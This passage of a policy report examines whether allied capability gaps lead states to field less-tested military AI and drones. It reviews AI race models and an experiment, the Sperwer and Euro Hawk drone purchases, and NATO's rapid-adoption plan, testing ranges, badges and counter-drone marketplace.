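*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm outpaces that knowledge, both face a risk of disaster. Under some conditions the firms can settle into what the paper calls pacing. The follower always races until it draws level, while the leader can pause to let safety knowledge catch up. When the danger is high enough, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing course. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for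 a while.

This is the closest any of these models comes to implying that being behind is itself a reason to hurry. But the risk in this model depends only on the most advanced capability, so the follower's hurry adds no danger while it remains behind. A weaker ally's poorly tested drones, by contrast, endanger the people around them however advanced American drones are.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading state and a laggard that each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. It gives the laggard's temptation to cut corners to catch up as a reason for including the gap between them in the model, so the temptation is an assumption and not a result.

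*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons AI labs go too fast. They compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing labs have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with about 4 per cent if they follow a common rule on speed. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 per cent of that difference if it is done first. It closes less if the other cause is removed first, and the average across the two orders is 65 per cent. If every lab published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the coordinated pace.

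Gan's numbers rest on assumed inputs, but in Gan's model, as in the older ones, most of the danger comes from having something to win. An ally with little to lose has no strong reason to skip tests in any of the three models.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated race to develop AI. Their game comes from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which players copy the strategies that earn the most. Unsafe players move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings.

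In a short race for a large prize, when unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, Han and colleagues predict three outcomes:

- If the risk of a setback is below about 33 per cent, players choose unsafe development, and as a group they are better off for it.
- Between about 33 and 78 per cent, they still choose unsafe development, although all of them would do better if everyone were safe.
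- Above about 78 per cent, safe development takes over.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. They could see each other's previous choices and progress. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

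The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Each player's risk of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on their group. In the 60 per cent group, someone who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent risk. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, and those who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race.

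### What the experiment found

The main analysis covers 2,888 choices made by 338 participants from the second round onward. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, and both failed.

Participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had expected the group facing the higher risk to choose Safe more often. Participants' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, did not predict their behaviour in the race either, though the researchers had expected it to.

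The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after the first results differed from their model's predictions. Its members chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time. But South Africans made up 69 per cent of this group, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the other two. The difference in Unsafe choices between the groups was no longer statistically significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk.

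The finding about falling behind comes from exploratory analysis; the researchers had not registered it as a prediction. In their fullest model, when both players chose Safe in the previous round, the coefficient on being one step further ahead is −0.296 (p = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). A player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe when level would then have about a 57 per cent chance when one step behind.

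This result is significant only if the analysis also controls for each player's choice in the first round. Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113). A different type of regression, which the researchers had planned in advance to study attitudes to risk, gives a p-value of 0.064 for the same effect.

The effect also depends on what the player did last. Adding up the coefficients from the fullest model gives these estimates:

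| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step behind |
| --- | --- |
| Both players chose Safe | up 34% |
| Player chose Safe, opponent chose Unsafe | up 8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent chose Safe | down 16% |
| Both players chose Unsafe | down 19% |

Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind were less likely to choose it again than those who were ahead. The difference between players who had just chosen Safe and those who had just chosen Unsafe is better supported than the headline effect (p = 0.011). In a simpler model that ignores these combinations, falling behind does not increase Unsafe play, and if anything, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

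The title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development is too strong for this evidence. The result has a p-value of 0.048 and comes from one of several exploratory models, so it could easily be due to chance. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves warn against reading the coefficients as causal, because each choice depends on everything both players have done before.

The stronger finding is that players responded to what their opponent did. In the fullest model, a player who had just chosen Safe had 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe (p = 0.002). If ministries behave the same way, seeing another state cut its tests could matter more than being behind it.

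The rules also gave trailing players a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Unsafe always earned more in the current round, and the loser faced no risk of a setback, so a player who was certain to lose would earn the most by choosing Unsafe every time. The researchers suggest that a fear of falling behind explains the pattern, but it is impossible to tell from the choices alone whether players acted out of this fear or to earn more.

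### From players to defence ministries

The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes. Test engineers, lawyers, auditors and parliament can each slow a defence ministry's purchase. A ministry also has its own testing rules, while the players had no earlier standard to lower. But the people in a ministry who approve a system may never be near it when it fails, whereas each player personally bore the consequences of a setback.

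The experiment included only pairs of rivals, with no allied pairs and nobody developing a technology without a competitor. It therefore cannot show whether competition made people less careful, or whether they would have behaved differently if they had benefited from the other player's success.

Interoperability also differs from a race with a single prize. If NATO asks its members to connect their drones to a shared network, all of them can succeed without taking anything from the others. A deadline can still make them hurry, but they are then trying to meet the deadline, not beat each other.

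A setback in the experiment harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a weaker ally's faulty targeting software could also kill allied soldiers or send false detections across a shared network. This difference may not matter much in the theoretical models. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results hold when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and Han and colleagues report that theirs hold when setbacks affect other players too. But the experiment did not test whether people take more care when their risks could also harm someone else, or less care because someone else would share the harm.

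The rule that losers face no setback is even less realistic. If a weaker ally fields a badly tested drone, the drone may fail whether or not the ally catches up with the United States. That risk should make the ally more cautious than a trailing player in the game, provided its ministers know how little testing the drone has had.

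## Earlier drones bought to work with allies: Sperwer and Euro Hawk

Canada and Denmark bought the same French surveillance drone, the Sperwer, and both accepted it before anyone had tested it fully. Canada was flying it over Kabul about four months after asking for bids. Denmark spent six years trying to make it work, never sent it on a mission and sold its aircraft to Canada. Germany cancelled the Euro Hawk, a drone derived from an American design, in 2013 because certifying it would have cost too much. Neither drone was AI in today's sense, but the public record of these purchases is fuller than that of most AI purchases.

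### Denmark bought early and slowly

In the 1990s the Danish army wanted a drone that could find targets for its artillery in a European war and also serve on missions abroad. Its specification called for a fully developed system that would be available 85 per cent of the time. Denmark's national audit office found that none of the four systems it seriously considered was fully developed or well tested, according to Rigsrevisionen's *Beretning til statsrevisorerne om forsvarets anskaffelse og afvikling af Tårnfalken* (2006). (Tårnfalken, the kestrel, was the Danish name for the Sperwer.)

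The buyers knew this. *Advokatundersøgelse af forsvarets anskaffelse og afvikling af Tårnfalken* (Magid, 2007), a lawyer's inquiry for the defence ministry, quotes the project team's warnings from October 1998 that the Sperwer had flown for 40 hours at most and had crashed twice in front of Danish, Finnish and Belgian visitors, both times because the engine overheated. The team set out the option of waiting but also warned that Denmark could end up alone with its drone unless it picked one that other countries had already bought. The Netherlands and Sweden had chosen the Sperwer.

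The army's operational command recommended delaying the contract by 6 to 12 months, and the air force's procurement command wanted to wait a year. The project's senior leaders went ahead anyway in December 1998. According to Rigsrevisionen, they thought it was important to be involved from the start. The ministry did not tell parliament's finance committee that the drone was unfinished.

An aircraft crashed during the factory test in October 2001. The procurement command logged 147 points: 47 faults, 33 incidents, 4 critical problems and 63 test items the testers never reached. It rejected the test, then signed an acceptance a couple of weeks later and took the drones home, knowing they only partly worked. The unfinished items moved to a later test in Denmark. The military said it wanted to limit the delay because the supplier was late, and did not cite an allied deadline.

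The army received the system in September 2002. After a series of incidents, including two crashes, the drone lost its airworthiness certificate in June 2003 and did not fly again until July 2004. An emergency landing led to a second flight ban in February 2005. Some spare parts took up to 18 months to arrive, and at times the unit could keep only one aircraft fit to fly.

Denmark did consider using the drone abroad. Forsvarskommandoen's *Undersøgelse af fjernopklaringssystemet Tårnfalken* (2005), a briefing by the Danish Defence Command, compared ending the programme at once with sending the Sperwer on an international mission before retiring it. The mission option would have required a budget of 196 million kroner, against 51 million for ending the programme at once. The command judged the mission option high-risk and recommended ending the programme. After selling the aircraft to Canada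 and settling with the manufacturer, Denmark had lost about 285 million kroner, according to Forsvarsministeriet's *Ministerredegørelse* (2006), the defence minister's reply to the auditors.

The Netherlands had similar technical trouble with the Sperwer but held the manufacturer, Sagem, more firmly to a maintenance agreement signed at the outset. In 2005 the Dutch assigned their system to NATO's reaction forces. A buyer willing to work through the drone's faults first could therefore commit it to the alliance.

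### Canada bought in 17 weeks

Canada took command of NATO's multinational brigade in Kabul in August 2003. Garrett-Rempel (2015), in *Will JUSTAS Prevail?*, an article in the Canadian air force's journal, writes that Canada bought the Sperwer to support the Kabul mission and to meet a commitment to NATO to acquire drones by 2004. The government skipped open competition under a clause for unforeseeable emergencies that left no time for one. But FlightGlobal reported that the army had wanted a drone like this since 1975, and tight budgets had kept it from buying one. The need was urgent partly because Canada had put off the purchase for so long.

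Canada first flew the drone over Kabul in November 2003, only 17 weeks after the call for bids. It placed its order within about three months of Denmark grounding the same type. Whether Canadian officials knew about the grounding is unclear.

Three kinds of preparation suffered, including airworthiness, the assurance that an aircraft is safe to fly. Mongeon, a Canadian major, reports in his staff college paper *Disjointed Capability Acquisition Process of Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles* that airworthiness questions were still open when the drone deployed. The military's experimentation centre had not tested the Sperwer before the army chose it, although drones with a better test record were on the market. In 2005 the Sperwer still needed more tests before it could be certified for Canadian airspace. Mongeon was arguing that the army should not buy drones on its own, so he had a reason to emphasize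 what went wrong, but he had little to gain by inventing such specific claims about procedure.

The Sperwer also went to Kabul without high-altitude testing. No Sperwer had taken off from higher than about 1,000 metres, and Major Jacques Gobin, the deputy programme manager, told FlightGlobal that Kabul meant going to almost three times that. Sagem and the Canadian military knew that the drone had never operated anywhere so high and hot, according to *Canada's introduction to a deadly game of drones*, an article from Ingenium, Canada's national science museums. By the summer of 2004, thin air generally limited launches to between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m.

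Training was short too. The artillery soldiers in the crews, who worked alongside a pilot or air navigator, took a four-week ground course and then spent two weeks with Sagem in France. Gobin said this was not enough and called it "part of the price we paid for doing it quickly". The Dutch army sent Sperwer operators to Kabul to advise the crews, so an ally supplied some of the experience they had not gained in training.

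### Why the drones crashed

Canada lost its first Sperwer on 21 November 2003. The landing zone was on the side of a mountain, where the winds were unpredictable, and a gust pitched the aircraft's nose up just as its parachute was opening. Canada lost a second Sperwer two months later, when the crew took manual control during the approach and descended before the drone had cleared a ridge. Nobody responded to the alarms that sounded in the control station for 30 seconds.

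By then Canada had bought two more aircraft, and all six had crashed or needed major repairs, as Trimble reported at the time. Gobin blamed the second crash entirely on human error, not on a basic problem with the drone. More training might have prevented it, though the crew had rehearsed the landing several times in a simulator. The drones made 107 training and mission flights in eight months, and Gobin considered the deployment a success, but he had overseen the purchase and was not a neutral judge.

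The record from Canada's second deployment, to Kandahar, is more systematic. The air force took over the drone in March 2006 and began logging accidents in detail. *Peacetime Attrition Analysis of Selected Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Yu, 2008), a Canadian defence research note, lists 24 accidents with serious damage or worse up to July 2008, or about one for every 113 hours of operational flying. Technical faults caused about two-thirds of all recorded occurrences, including minor ones. Human error caused fewer than a fifth, none of them serious. Heat contributed because it could vaporise fuel in the pump and make the engine fail.

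Early drones crashed often, so these crashes are weak evidence of hurried testing. Denmark took years over its purchase and crashed its Sperwers too. Yu also finds the Canadian accident rate similar to American experience with the Pioneer, a smaller drone, although the two countries counted accidents differently. The evidence that Canada cut its preparations comes from the unresolved airworthiness questions and the short training, not from the crashes.

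### Germany refused to fly without a certificate

The Euro Hawk was a German version of the Global Hawk, an American drone that flies higher than airliners and can stay up for more than a day. Germany wanted it to intercept radio and radar signals, a job that crewed Breguet Atlantic aircraft had done until 2010.

Germany spent somewhat over €500 million on one Euro Hawk prototype and its sensors. Garrett-Rempel writes that it cancelled a one-billion-euro contract, but that figure is closer to the planned price of a whole fleet. Garrett-Rempel also writes that Germany cancelled because it feared that the European Aviation Safety Agency would not certify the drone. That agency does not certify military aircraft, so the certification decision lay with Germany's own military authorities.

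The drone had no automatic system for avoiding other aircraft, and the authorities lacked much of the American technical documentation they needed to check the design against German rules. The defence ministry estimated that certification would cost another €500 million to €600 million, with no guarantee of success. It stopped the programme in May 2013.

A parliamentary committee of inquiry then examined why the ministry had taken so long. The governing parties' majority cleared the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, while the opposition held him responsible. The federal audit office criticised the ministry for underestimating the certification problem and carrying on after the warnings. Germany was left without an aircraft for long-range signals interception and did not order replacements until 2021, when it chose three crewed business jets.

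NATO did get a Global Hawk derivative certified in Europe for its Alliance Ground Surveillance fleet, which Germany helped to pay for. The fleet has five aircraft, based at Sigonella in Sicily. Italy's military airworthiness authority reviewed the design and issued a type certificate before the fleet became operational in 2021. The basic aircraft could therefore be certified in Europe, but this doesn't show that Germany could have obtained a certificate in 2013 for a reasonable price. NATO obtained its certificate years later, from another country's authority and for a version with different sensors.

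### The four questions

| | Canada | Denmark | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behind its ally? | Yes, it had no drones of this kind in service | Yes, likewise | Yes, in high-altitude drones |
| Did an alliance demand shape the decision? | Yes, through the Kabul mission and the 2004 commitment | Slightly, in the choice of type | Probably not much; it was replacing its own aircraft |
| Testing below its own norm? | Probably, on airworthiness | Yes, at acceptance | No |
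| Same outcome without the alliance? | Unlikely so soon | Probably | Probably |

Canada comes closest to the suspected chain from a capability gap with allies to rushed fielding. It had made a specific commitment to acquire drones by 2004, and without the NATO mission the army would probably have gone on waiting for money. But the pressure came mainly from Canada's need to see what was around the soldiers it was about to send into a dangerous city, rather than from a gap with the United States. A state sending troops there without allies would have had the same reason to hurry.

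Canada's norm is also hard to identify. Mongeon notes that Canada had no clear policy for buying drones, so skipping the experimentation centre may not have broken any rule. Airworthiness is a better standard to judge by, because Canadian law already made the air force responsible for overseeing all military flying.

Denmark's norm is easier to identify because the army had written that it wanted a finished system, and the contract included a factory test. Denmark fell short of both. It chose the Sperwer partly because it wanted to buy what other countries were buying, but its eagerness to be involved from the start and its impatience with a late supplier explain most of the rest of the shortfall.

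### Urgency, authority and airspace

Urgency best explains Canada's speed. The army's request had gone unmet for 28 years, and then it was met in four months. Denmark had no mission that depended on the drone, so it could ground its fleet for a year with little military harm.

Where the aircraft would fly also mattered. Canada flew the Sperwer, which weighed about 350 kilograms, over populated areas of Kabul while it was still uncertified for Canadian airspace. The people under it were mostly Afghans. Euro Hawk was to operate from a German base, so Germany had no comparable way around its own rules. But a foreign mission alone was not enough to persuade a government to take the risk, since Denmark considered one in 2005 and declined.

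The strength of the certifying authority is harder to judge. Denmark's system grounded the Sperwer twice, yet it had let the procurement command accept a drone that failed its factory test. In Canada, the army bought the Sperwer largely by itself, although the air force had the legal responsibility and the expertise. When the air force took charge in 2006, stronger oversight improved the records but could not make the Sperwer reliable, and serious accidents continued at a high rate.

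Canada had an urgent mission, foreign airspace and divided authority all at once, and three countries are too few to separate the effects of these factors. Most likely, urgency made Canada willing to accept the risk, and the rule that might have stopped it did not apply abroad.

### Software that changes after delivery

The launch limit at Kabul is the same problem as the classifier trained on desert images, but it was easier because engineers knew that altitude was the important difference. A ministry sending a classifier to a new region may not know which differences to test for.

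Denmark put off its 63 unfinished test items once, at delivery. Software can create a similar list of untested items with every update, and a supplier can install an update on every screen overnight. Changing the Sperwer was slower and more visible. When Canada bought the Danish aircraft, Sagem needed a separate contract to bring them up to Canadian specifications, according to a company announcement in SpaceWar, *Sagem Defense Securite Transforms Danish UAVs For Canadian Forces* (2006).

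The power to ground a fleet carries over less well to military AI. Denmark could use it because a drone crash is hard to overlook, but a program's failure to spot a tank may go unnoticed. Airworthiness authorities also check whether an aircraft will fall or collide with something, not whether its software correctly identifies what the camera sees, so a drone with a poor classifier could still be certified. Command software does not fly, so the rule that stopped Euro Hawk would not apply to it.

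A ministry that finds a fault in a software update can often go back to the last version it tested, an option the Sperwer didn't offer. To do this, the ministry must have kept that version, and somebody must have the authority to order the change.

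## NATO's 24-month adoption plan and shared testing

Since June 2025, all 32 NATO members have aimed to put new military technology into service within about 24 months of identifying a need for it. This target is broader than Canada's promise to NATO to acquire drones by 2004, and it is the alliance's clearest written demand for speed. The plan does not call for less testing, and some of its measures should give small states access to tests they could not afford alone. But it sets numerical targets only for speed, not for the quality of testing. In the counter-drone marketplace, an early trial of the new approach, NATO planned to sign contracts before running its own tests.

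### What the allies agreed

Heads of state and government endorsed NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) on 25 June 2025, at their summit in The Hague. It has three time limits:

- 24 months from identifying a need to acquiring a new product and integrating it into the armed forces
- 12 months for "incremental" TEVV and integration, starting when a ministry has identified potential solutions
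- 3 months for market research

The words "in general" qualify all three, and a footnote allows the 24 months to vary with the product and its maturity. The main target, as first stated, is to acquire and integrate a product within 24 months, but under a later passage, allies need only be able to acquire it and begin integration by then.

The stages can overlap, but if they ran one after another, market research and testing would take 15 months and leave 9 for funding, contracts and delivery. Integration and testing share the same 12 months, so a delay in connecting a drone to the army's radios leaves less time for trials.

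Whether 12 months is too short depends on the system. If a ministry picks the snow classifier as a candidate in March, its 12 months include only one winter. If the classifier fails in January, the developers have about two months to retrain it and repeat the trial in snow. If they can't, the ministry must miss the target, restrict the classifier to other seasons or field it without a successful winter test. Developers can retest a radio in any month if it works the same way all year.

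The word "incremental" could let a ministry approve the classifier for summer use first and extend the approval after a good winter trial. But NATO doesn't define the term, so a ministry could also describe an unfinished test programme as an increment. Denmark put off part of the Sperwer's testing in much the same way.

### Which risks a ministry may take

The plan calls for a mindset "embracing more acquisition and procedural risks", but the published text doesn't define either kind of risk. On a narrow reading, ministries may take more chances with money and paperwork without exposing soldiers to untested systems. For example, they might back a start-up that later goes bankrupt, or buy ten drones and then abandon the type.

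The allies' language on risk can also be read more broadly. Defence ministries commonly count poor performance as an acquisition risk, along with high costs and delays. A test is also a procedure, so an official could call a shortened trial a procedural risk. In one passage, the allies commit to "embracing more risk at early stages" without specifying which risk.

Most of the text supports the narrow reading. Failures do the least harm in early stages, and the advice to "fail fast" makes sense on a test range but not in a brigade. One of the plan's three main parts covers using tests to reduce the risks of new products. A NATO official rejected the wider reading in February 2026, telling UK Defence Journal, a British news site, that faster adoption did not mean giving troops "risky technology". He said ministries could buy commercial off-the-shelf products in six to nine months and should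 rely on proven commercial technology where possible. That is reasonable for a drone's motors and airframe, but less reassuring for target-recognition software, which may have no record of civilian use.

The allies also promised to follow international law and NATO's Principles of Responsible Use. For AI, these are the six principles in the alliance's 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under the reliability principle, the most relevant to testing, allies commit to define what each AI system is for and to test its safety, security and robustness in that use throughout its life, including through NATO or national certification.

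A ministry therefore cannot cite the plan as permission to skip testing. But the reliability principle sets no pass mark or minimum number of trials, so one ministry could test a classifier for three months, another for three years, and both could say they had complied. Judging whether a project's tests were good enough is also harder than checking whether it met a 24-month target, because it requires access to the results and people who understand them.

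### Targets, money and the July 2026 package

NATO cannot force a ministry to meet the target. Members develop their forces almost entirely on their own and are responsible for carrying out the plan under national rules. The published text sets no penalty for lateness.

Pressure is more likely to come through capability targets, the forces and equipment that NATO's defence planners ask each member to provide. The plan ties new technology to these targets, so they are the best place to look for demands on a specific ally. But because NATO keeps each country's targets secret, outsiders usually cannot tell whether an AI purchase is meant to meet one.

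NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* describes innovation as an important aspect of the allies' 2025 pledge to invest 5 per cent of GDP a year in defence and related areas. To support that pledge, the adoption plan commits them to setting aside "adequate resources" for rapid adoption. Trials also cost money, so the pledge doesn't in itself favour buying over testing. But a budget can grow faster than a ministry can hire test engineers, and purchases use up a budget more quickly than trials do.

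At their Ankara summit in July 2026, the allies added the Innovation Scale-Up Package. They agreed to aim for a larger share of new products in their armed forces, taking into account how those products could help meet capability targets. NATO said a catalogue of alternative products for meeting the targets was already in a pilot phase. An ally short of conventional air defence might therefore try to fill part of the gap with interceptor drones, which would give it a reason to field them soon.

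The package also links trials to contracts arranged in advance, so a ministry can quickly buy a product that does well. This should encourage testing, because a company has to go through a trial to get the contract. It also gives everyone who wants the sale more to lose from a bad result.

Much of the rest of the package is industrial policy. The allies call on private investors to put a significantly larger share of their capital into new defence technology over three years. The package also sets up the NATO Engine, a network through which small companies can rent factory capacity. NATO takes no part in these rental deals. A new production line can introduce faults that the tested version didn't have, but the package does not require companies to retest their products after moving production to a rented factory. A government that buys early under this package may be following NATO, supporting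 its own start-ups, or both.

The plan's stated reason for haste doesn't fit the suspected link between capability gaps inside alliances and less-tested AI. The plan says that "strategic competitors and potential adversaries" are narrowing the alliance's technological lead. It doesn't mention any gap between the United States and its allies, and the 24-month target applies to the United States as well. In May 2026 a NATO official told UK Defence Journal that American officials were very big supporters of the plan. In terms of the race models, the plan reflects enmity toward Russia and China. Weaker allies may still find the target harder to meet, since they have fewer people to run the tests.

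### Tests that a small state could not afford

Much of the cost of testing stays the same however little a state buys. An army buying five counter-drone systems needs a firing range, target drones, instruments and engineers, much like an army buying five hundred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full set of trials costs €3 million and a small state plans to spend €10 million on equipment. Paying for the trials by itself would add 30 per cent to its bill. If six states shared the trials, each would pay €0.5 million. The small state could then spend another €0.5 million on trials in its own terrain and still pay only a third of the cost of testing by itself.

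NATO's Innovation Ranges could provide shared trials of this kind. They are permanent sites where companies test products in realistic conditions. By May 2026, six were operating as pilots, in Latvia, Estonia, Finland, Sweden, Italy and the Netherlands. Latvia's range at Sēlija was the most active, with five campaigns planned for the year. Seventeen companies took part in the first, in March. *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses mark Europe’s counter-drone* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports mixed results from the range that spring. *Ādažos un Sēlijā norisinās līdz šim vērienīgākais NATO jauno tehnoloģiju eksperiments* (Latvian Ministry of Defence, 2026) reports that a further series of NATO experiments began in October, including tests of counter-drone sensors and weapons.

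NATO wants test ranges to send observers to one another's tests to keep results comparable. Officials are also adapting a civilian European standard for testing counter-drone equipment, with help from Britain, the Netherlands and Latvia. They want something more flexible than a full standard so they can change the method as drones change.

Allies can also share test results. The plan calls for them to speed up cross-recognition of certification standards, under which one state accepts another's approval instead of repeating the work. NATO already has a similar arrangement for its Global Hawk fleet, which Italy certified and many allies helped to pay for. Cross-recognition is voluntary, and its usefulness depends on how closely conditions in the two countries match.

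Shared testing may therefore raise assurance in one state and lower it in another. A shared, independent trial gives a ministry much more evidence than the manufacturer's demonstration it would otherwise have relied on, but a ministry that would have run its own full evaluation ends up with less evidence if it accepts the shared result and does no further testing.

### What a badge covers

NATO plans to give an Innovation Badge to products that have gone through its tests. According to UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* (2026), the badge will show a counter-drone system's rating from one to ten for each of several uses, such as protecting a convoy or a stretch of border. A senior NATO official said the badge was "not a certification, but it's an assurance level by a trusted party". He compared it with Common Criteria, a scheme in which laboratories check security products against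 claims written beforehand.

An Innovation Badge tells a buyer how one version of a system performed in a particular use on a particular range, whereas a certificate would mean the system had met a fixed standard. A system that scored eight for convoy protection in September might do worse in December fog, and a buyer couldn't tell that from the score alone. The distinction is easy to lose. *NATO put technologies to the test at the Innovation Range event*, by Millog, a Finnish company that took part in the trials there, already refers to "Innovation Badge certifications".

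Updates are the hardest problem. A badge applies to the configuration that NATO tested, so a significant change will require another test, but a minor one may not. In May 2026 NATO was still negotiating with members over which changes count as significant. Retraining a classifier on a few thousand new images is hard to categorize because it may look minor but be significant.

Attackers also change their tactics. Claudio Palestini, NATO's head of innovation and technology adoption, said drone tactics in Ukraine had changed every two to three weeks on average between 2023 and 2025. The Latvian campaigns are two months apart, enough time for three or four such changes, so a badge could go out of date even if the manufacturer changed nothing. Retesting might deal with this, and NATO and its members are discussing how often companies should return for it.

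NATO does not appear to have said publicly who would be liable if a badge turned out to be wrong. A supplier's contract may require it to repair or replace a faulty system. The state that uses the system remains responsible under international law for what its forces do with it, and a badge cannot transfer that responsibility to NATO or to the country that hosted the test. But a procurement officer can cite the badge to defend the purchase after a failure, which could make officials too willing to rely on it.

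Badges could still give the small ally in the earlier example a reason to test, if its protector gave credit only for badged systems. NATO hopes badges will become close to an entry requirement for its counter-drone marketplace. But it also wants states to be able to buy badged systems without doing a national evaluation from scratch, so the benefit depends on how much a badge proves.

The first badges were due after the September 2026 test campaign. Whether NATO has awarded any is unclear.

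### Contracts before tests

The counter-drone marketplace has moved faster than the badges. It is a catalogue of systems for which NATO's communications and information agency, NCIA, has already run the competition and agreed contract terms. NCIA's *Notification of Intent to Invite Bids* (2025) excluded prototypes and allowed companies to offer only systems that armed forces in the alliance were already using and that had completed field testing in representative conditions.

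This is stronger than the plan's language about risk suggests, but the check behind it is weaker. A company's own government, which may want the export sale, had to sign a form certifying that the company had such a system. NCIA's *Invitation For Bids* (2026) then required no technical demonstration. The agency planned two contracts for each of nine combinations of system type and task, one for the best value and one for the cheapest system that met the technical requirements.

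In May 2026, Palestini said in Defense News' *NATO to cultivate vetted counter drone vendor pool for nations* that NATO would sign contracts by the summer so that members could start buying. It then planned to test the systems against standard procedures in September, to give buyers "reasonable assurance" of their performance. The promise became firmer in July, when Unmanned Airspace's *NATO to create C-UAS marketplace as allies announce USD 40 billion investment* reported that the marketplace would ensure that systems were "NATO-tested".

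NATO opened the counter-drone marketplace on 5 November 2026 with 16 systems from five companies. By then its description had changed again. The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026) reported that allied countries and Ukraine had already deployed the systems, and that NATO had set aside €3.1 million for members or NATO commands to test them further. It is unclear whether the standard tests planned for September took place before the launch.

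Use in Ukraine is better evidence than a sales demonstration, but it doesn't establish that a system will be suitable elsewhere. A jammer that works at the front may be unusable beside a civilian airport in peacetime, and software trained to recognise one kind of attack drone may miss another.

The €3.1 million is less than €200,000 per system and about 0.01 per cent of the $40 billion that allies plan to spend on counter-drone equipment over five years, though members also have their own test budgets. Some of the money may pay for short leases, since Palestini had said that common funding would let a state try a system for a month or two before deciding. For states that buy outright, the order includes testing and a one-year warranty that runs from provisional to final acceptance. A careful buyer therefore has several chances to find a fault before then.

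A buyer in a hurry can skip the trial lease. *Procurement in one day* (Cazalet, 2026) describes four standard tasks that the systems have to match. One is protecting a convoy up to 300 metres long, travelling at up to 50 kilometres an hour. A state with longer convoys would need more evidence that a system can protect them. NATO had not published the list of products, so outsiders could not check them against earlier test results.

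NCIA justified the marketplace by pointing to recent drone incursions into allied airspace, which had exposed gaps in air defence. This reason has little to do with the United States, since the incursions would have given the affected states a reason to buy quickly even if no ally had asked them to.

The US Army is opening its counter-drone marketplace to allies, according to *U.S. Army signs counter-UAS letter of intent with NATO allies* (Chomsky, 2026), and Poland has committed to buying from it. Polish forces might then meet NATO's 24-month adoption target while depending on American test results, good or bad.

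### Testing with the United States

Allies discussed shared testing of military AI well before the adoption plan. In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, a CSET brief, Stanley-Lockman (2021) called shared testing an important but neglected part of cooperation. She proposed using agreements the Pentagon already had with some allies, which let each country use the other's test sites and pay by the test. This is quicker than building a joint site because the countries don't have to negotiate a shared budget first.

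Her argument for testing abroad is partly technical. If a system performs predictably in a setting its developers don't know, that is some evidence that it can do more than pass their own tests. She also suggested working groups on documentation, continuous testing and attacks designed to fool AI systems. The United States could send staff to allied facilities under the same agreements.

The agreements left out many of the states under the most pressure. The 2021 list included Britain, Germany, Denmark and eight others, but not Poland or any Baltic country. Japan and South Korea also had no such agreement. NATO's ranges in Latvia and Estonia partly fill this gap. Stanley-Lockman also warned that allies may refuse to share test data because it reveals their systems' weaknesses. A badge with a score from one to ten avoids this problem by leaving out most of the data, but that makes it less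 useful to a buyer with unusual needs.

AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has gone further in testing AI jointly. In April 2023 the three countries flew a mixed group of drones at Upavon in southern England, using AI software to detect and track military vehicles. They retrained the models during flight and exchanged them with one another. Later that year, in South Australia, they tested how well robotic vehicles performed under attacks on their communications and navigation.

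Britain and Australia are both behind the United States in military AI, so these trials are a clear case of a capability gap leading to joint testing. But the trials explored what the technology could do, and no country was deciding whether to issue the drones to its troops. A ministry that fielded models retrained in flight would need to test each new version within minutes or limit what the software could do until someone had tested it. Joint trials among three close partners are also a poor guide to what NATO can achieve among 32 members who trust one another less.

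### Has any ally changed its tests?

It is unclear whether any ally has shortened or lengthened its testing because of the plan. At the start of December 2026 the plan was 17 months old, so no project that began under it had reached the 24-month limit, though some could have passed the 12-month limit for testing. A NATO official said in February there was already evidence that 24 months was reasonable, but his reported remarks included no figures.

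The visible changes so far are in allies' procurement. NCIA's *Allied procurement leaders convene at the inaugural NATO Allied Innovation Procurement Forum* (2026) records the first meeting of a group the plan called for, exactly a year after leaders endorsed the plan. The group is meant to let procurement officials exchange methods.

NATO DIANA (2025), the alliance's accelerator for defence start-ups, placed a contract on Britain's behalf to try out translation software for military medics. The software handles speech in 23 languages without a network connection. British medical staff are testing it before the ministry decides on a larger purchase, and if it does well, Britain can buy it without another competition. DIANA presents this as an example of the adoption plan in practice. The plan's effect on the trial is unclear, however, because the company entered the programme through a call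 for proposals in 2024, the year before the plan existed, and there is no comparison with how Britain would have tested the software otherwise.

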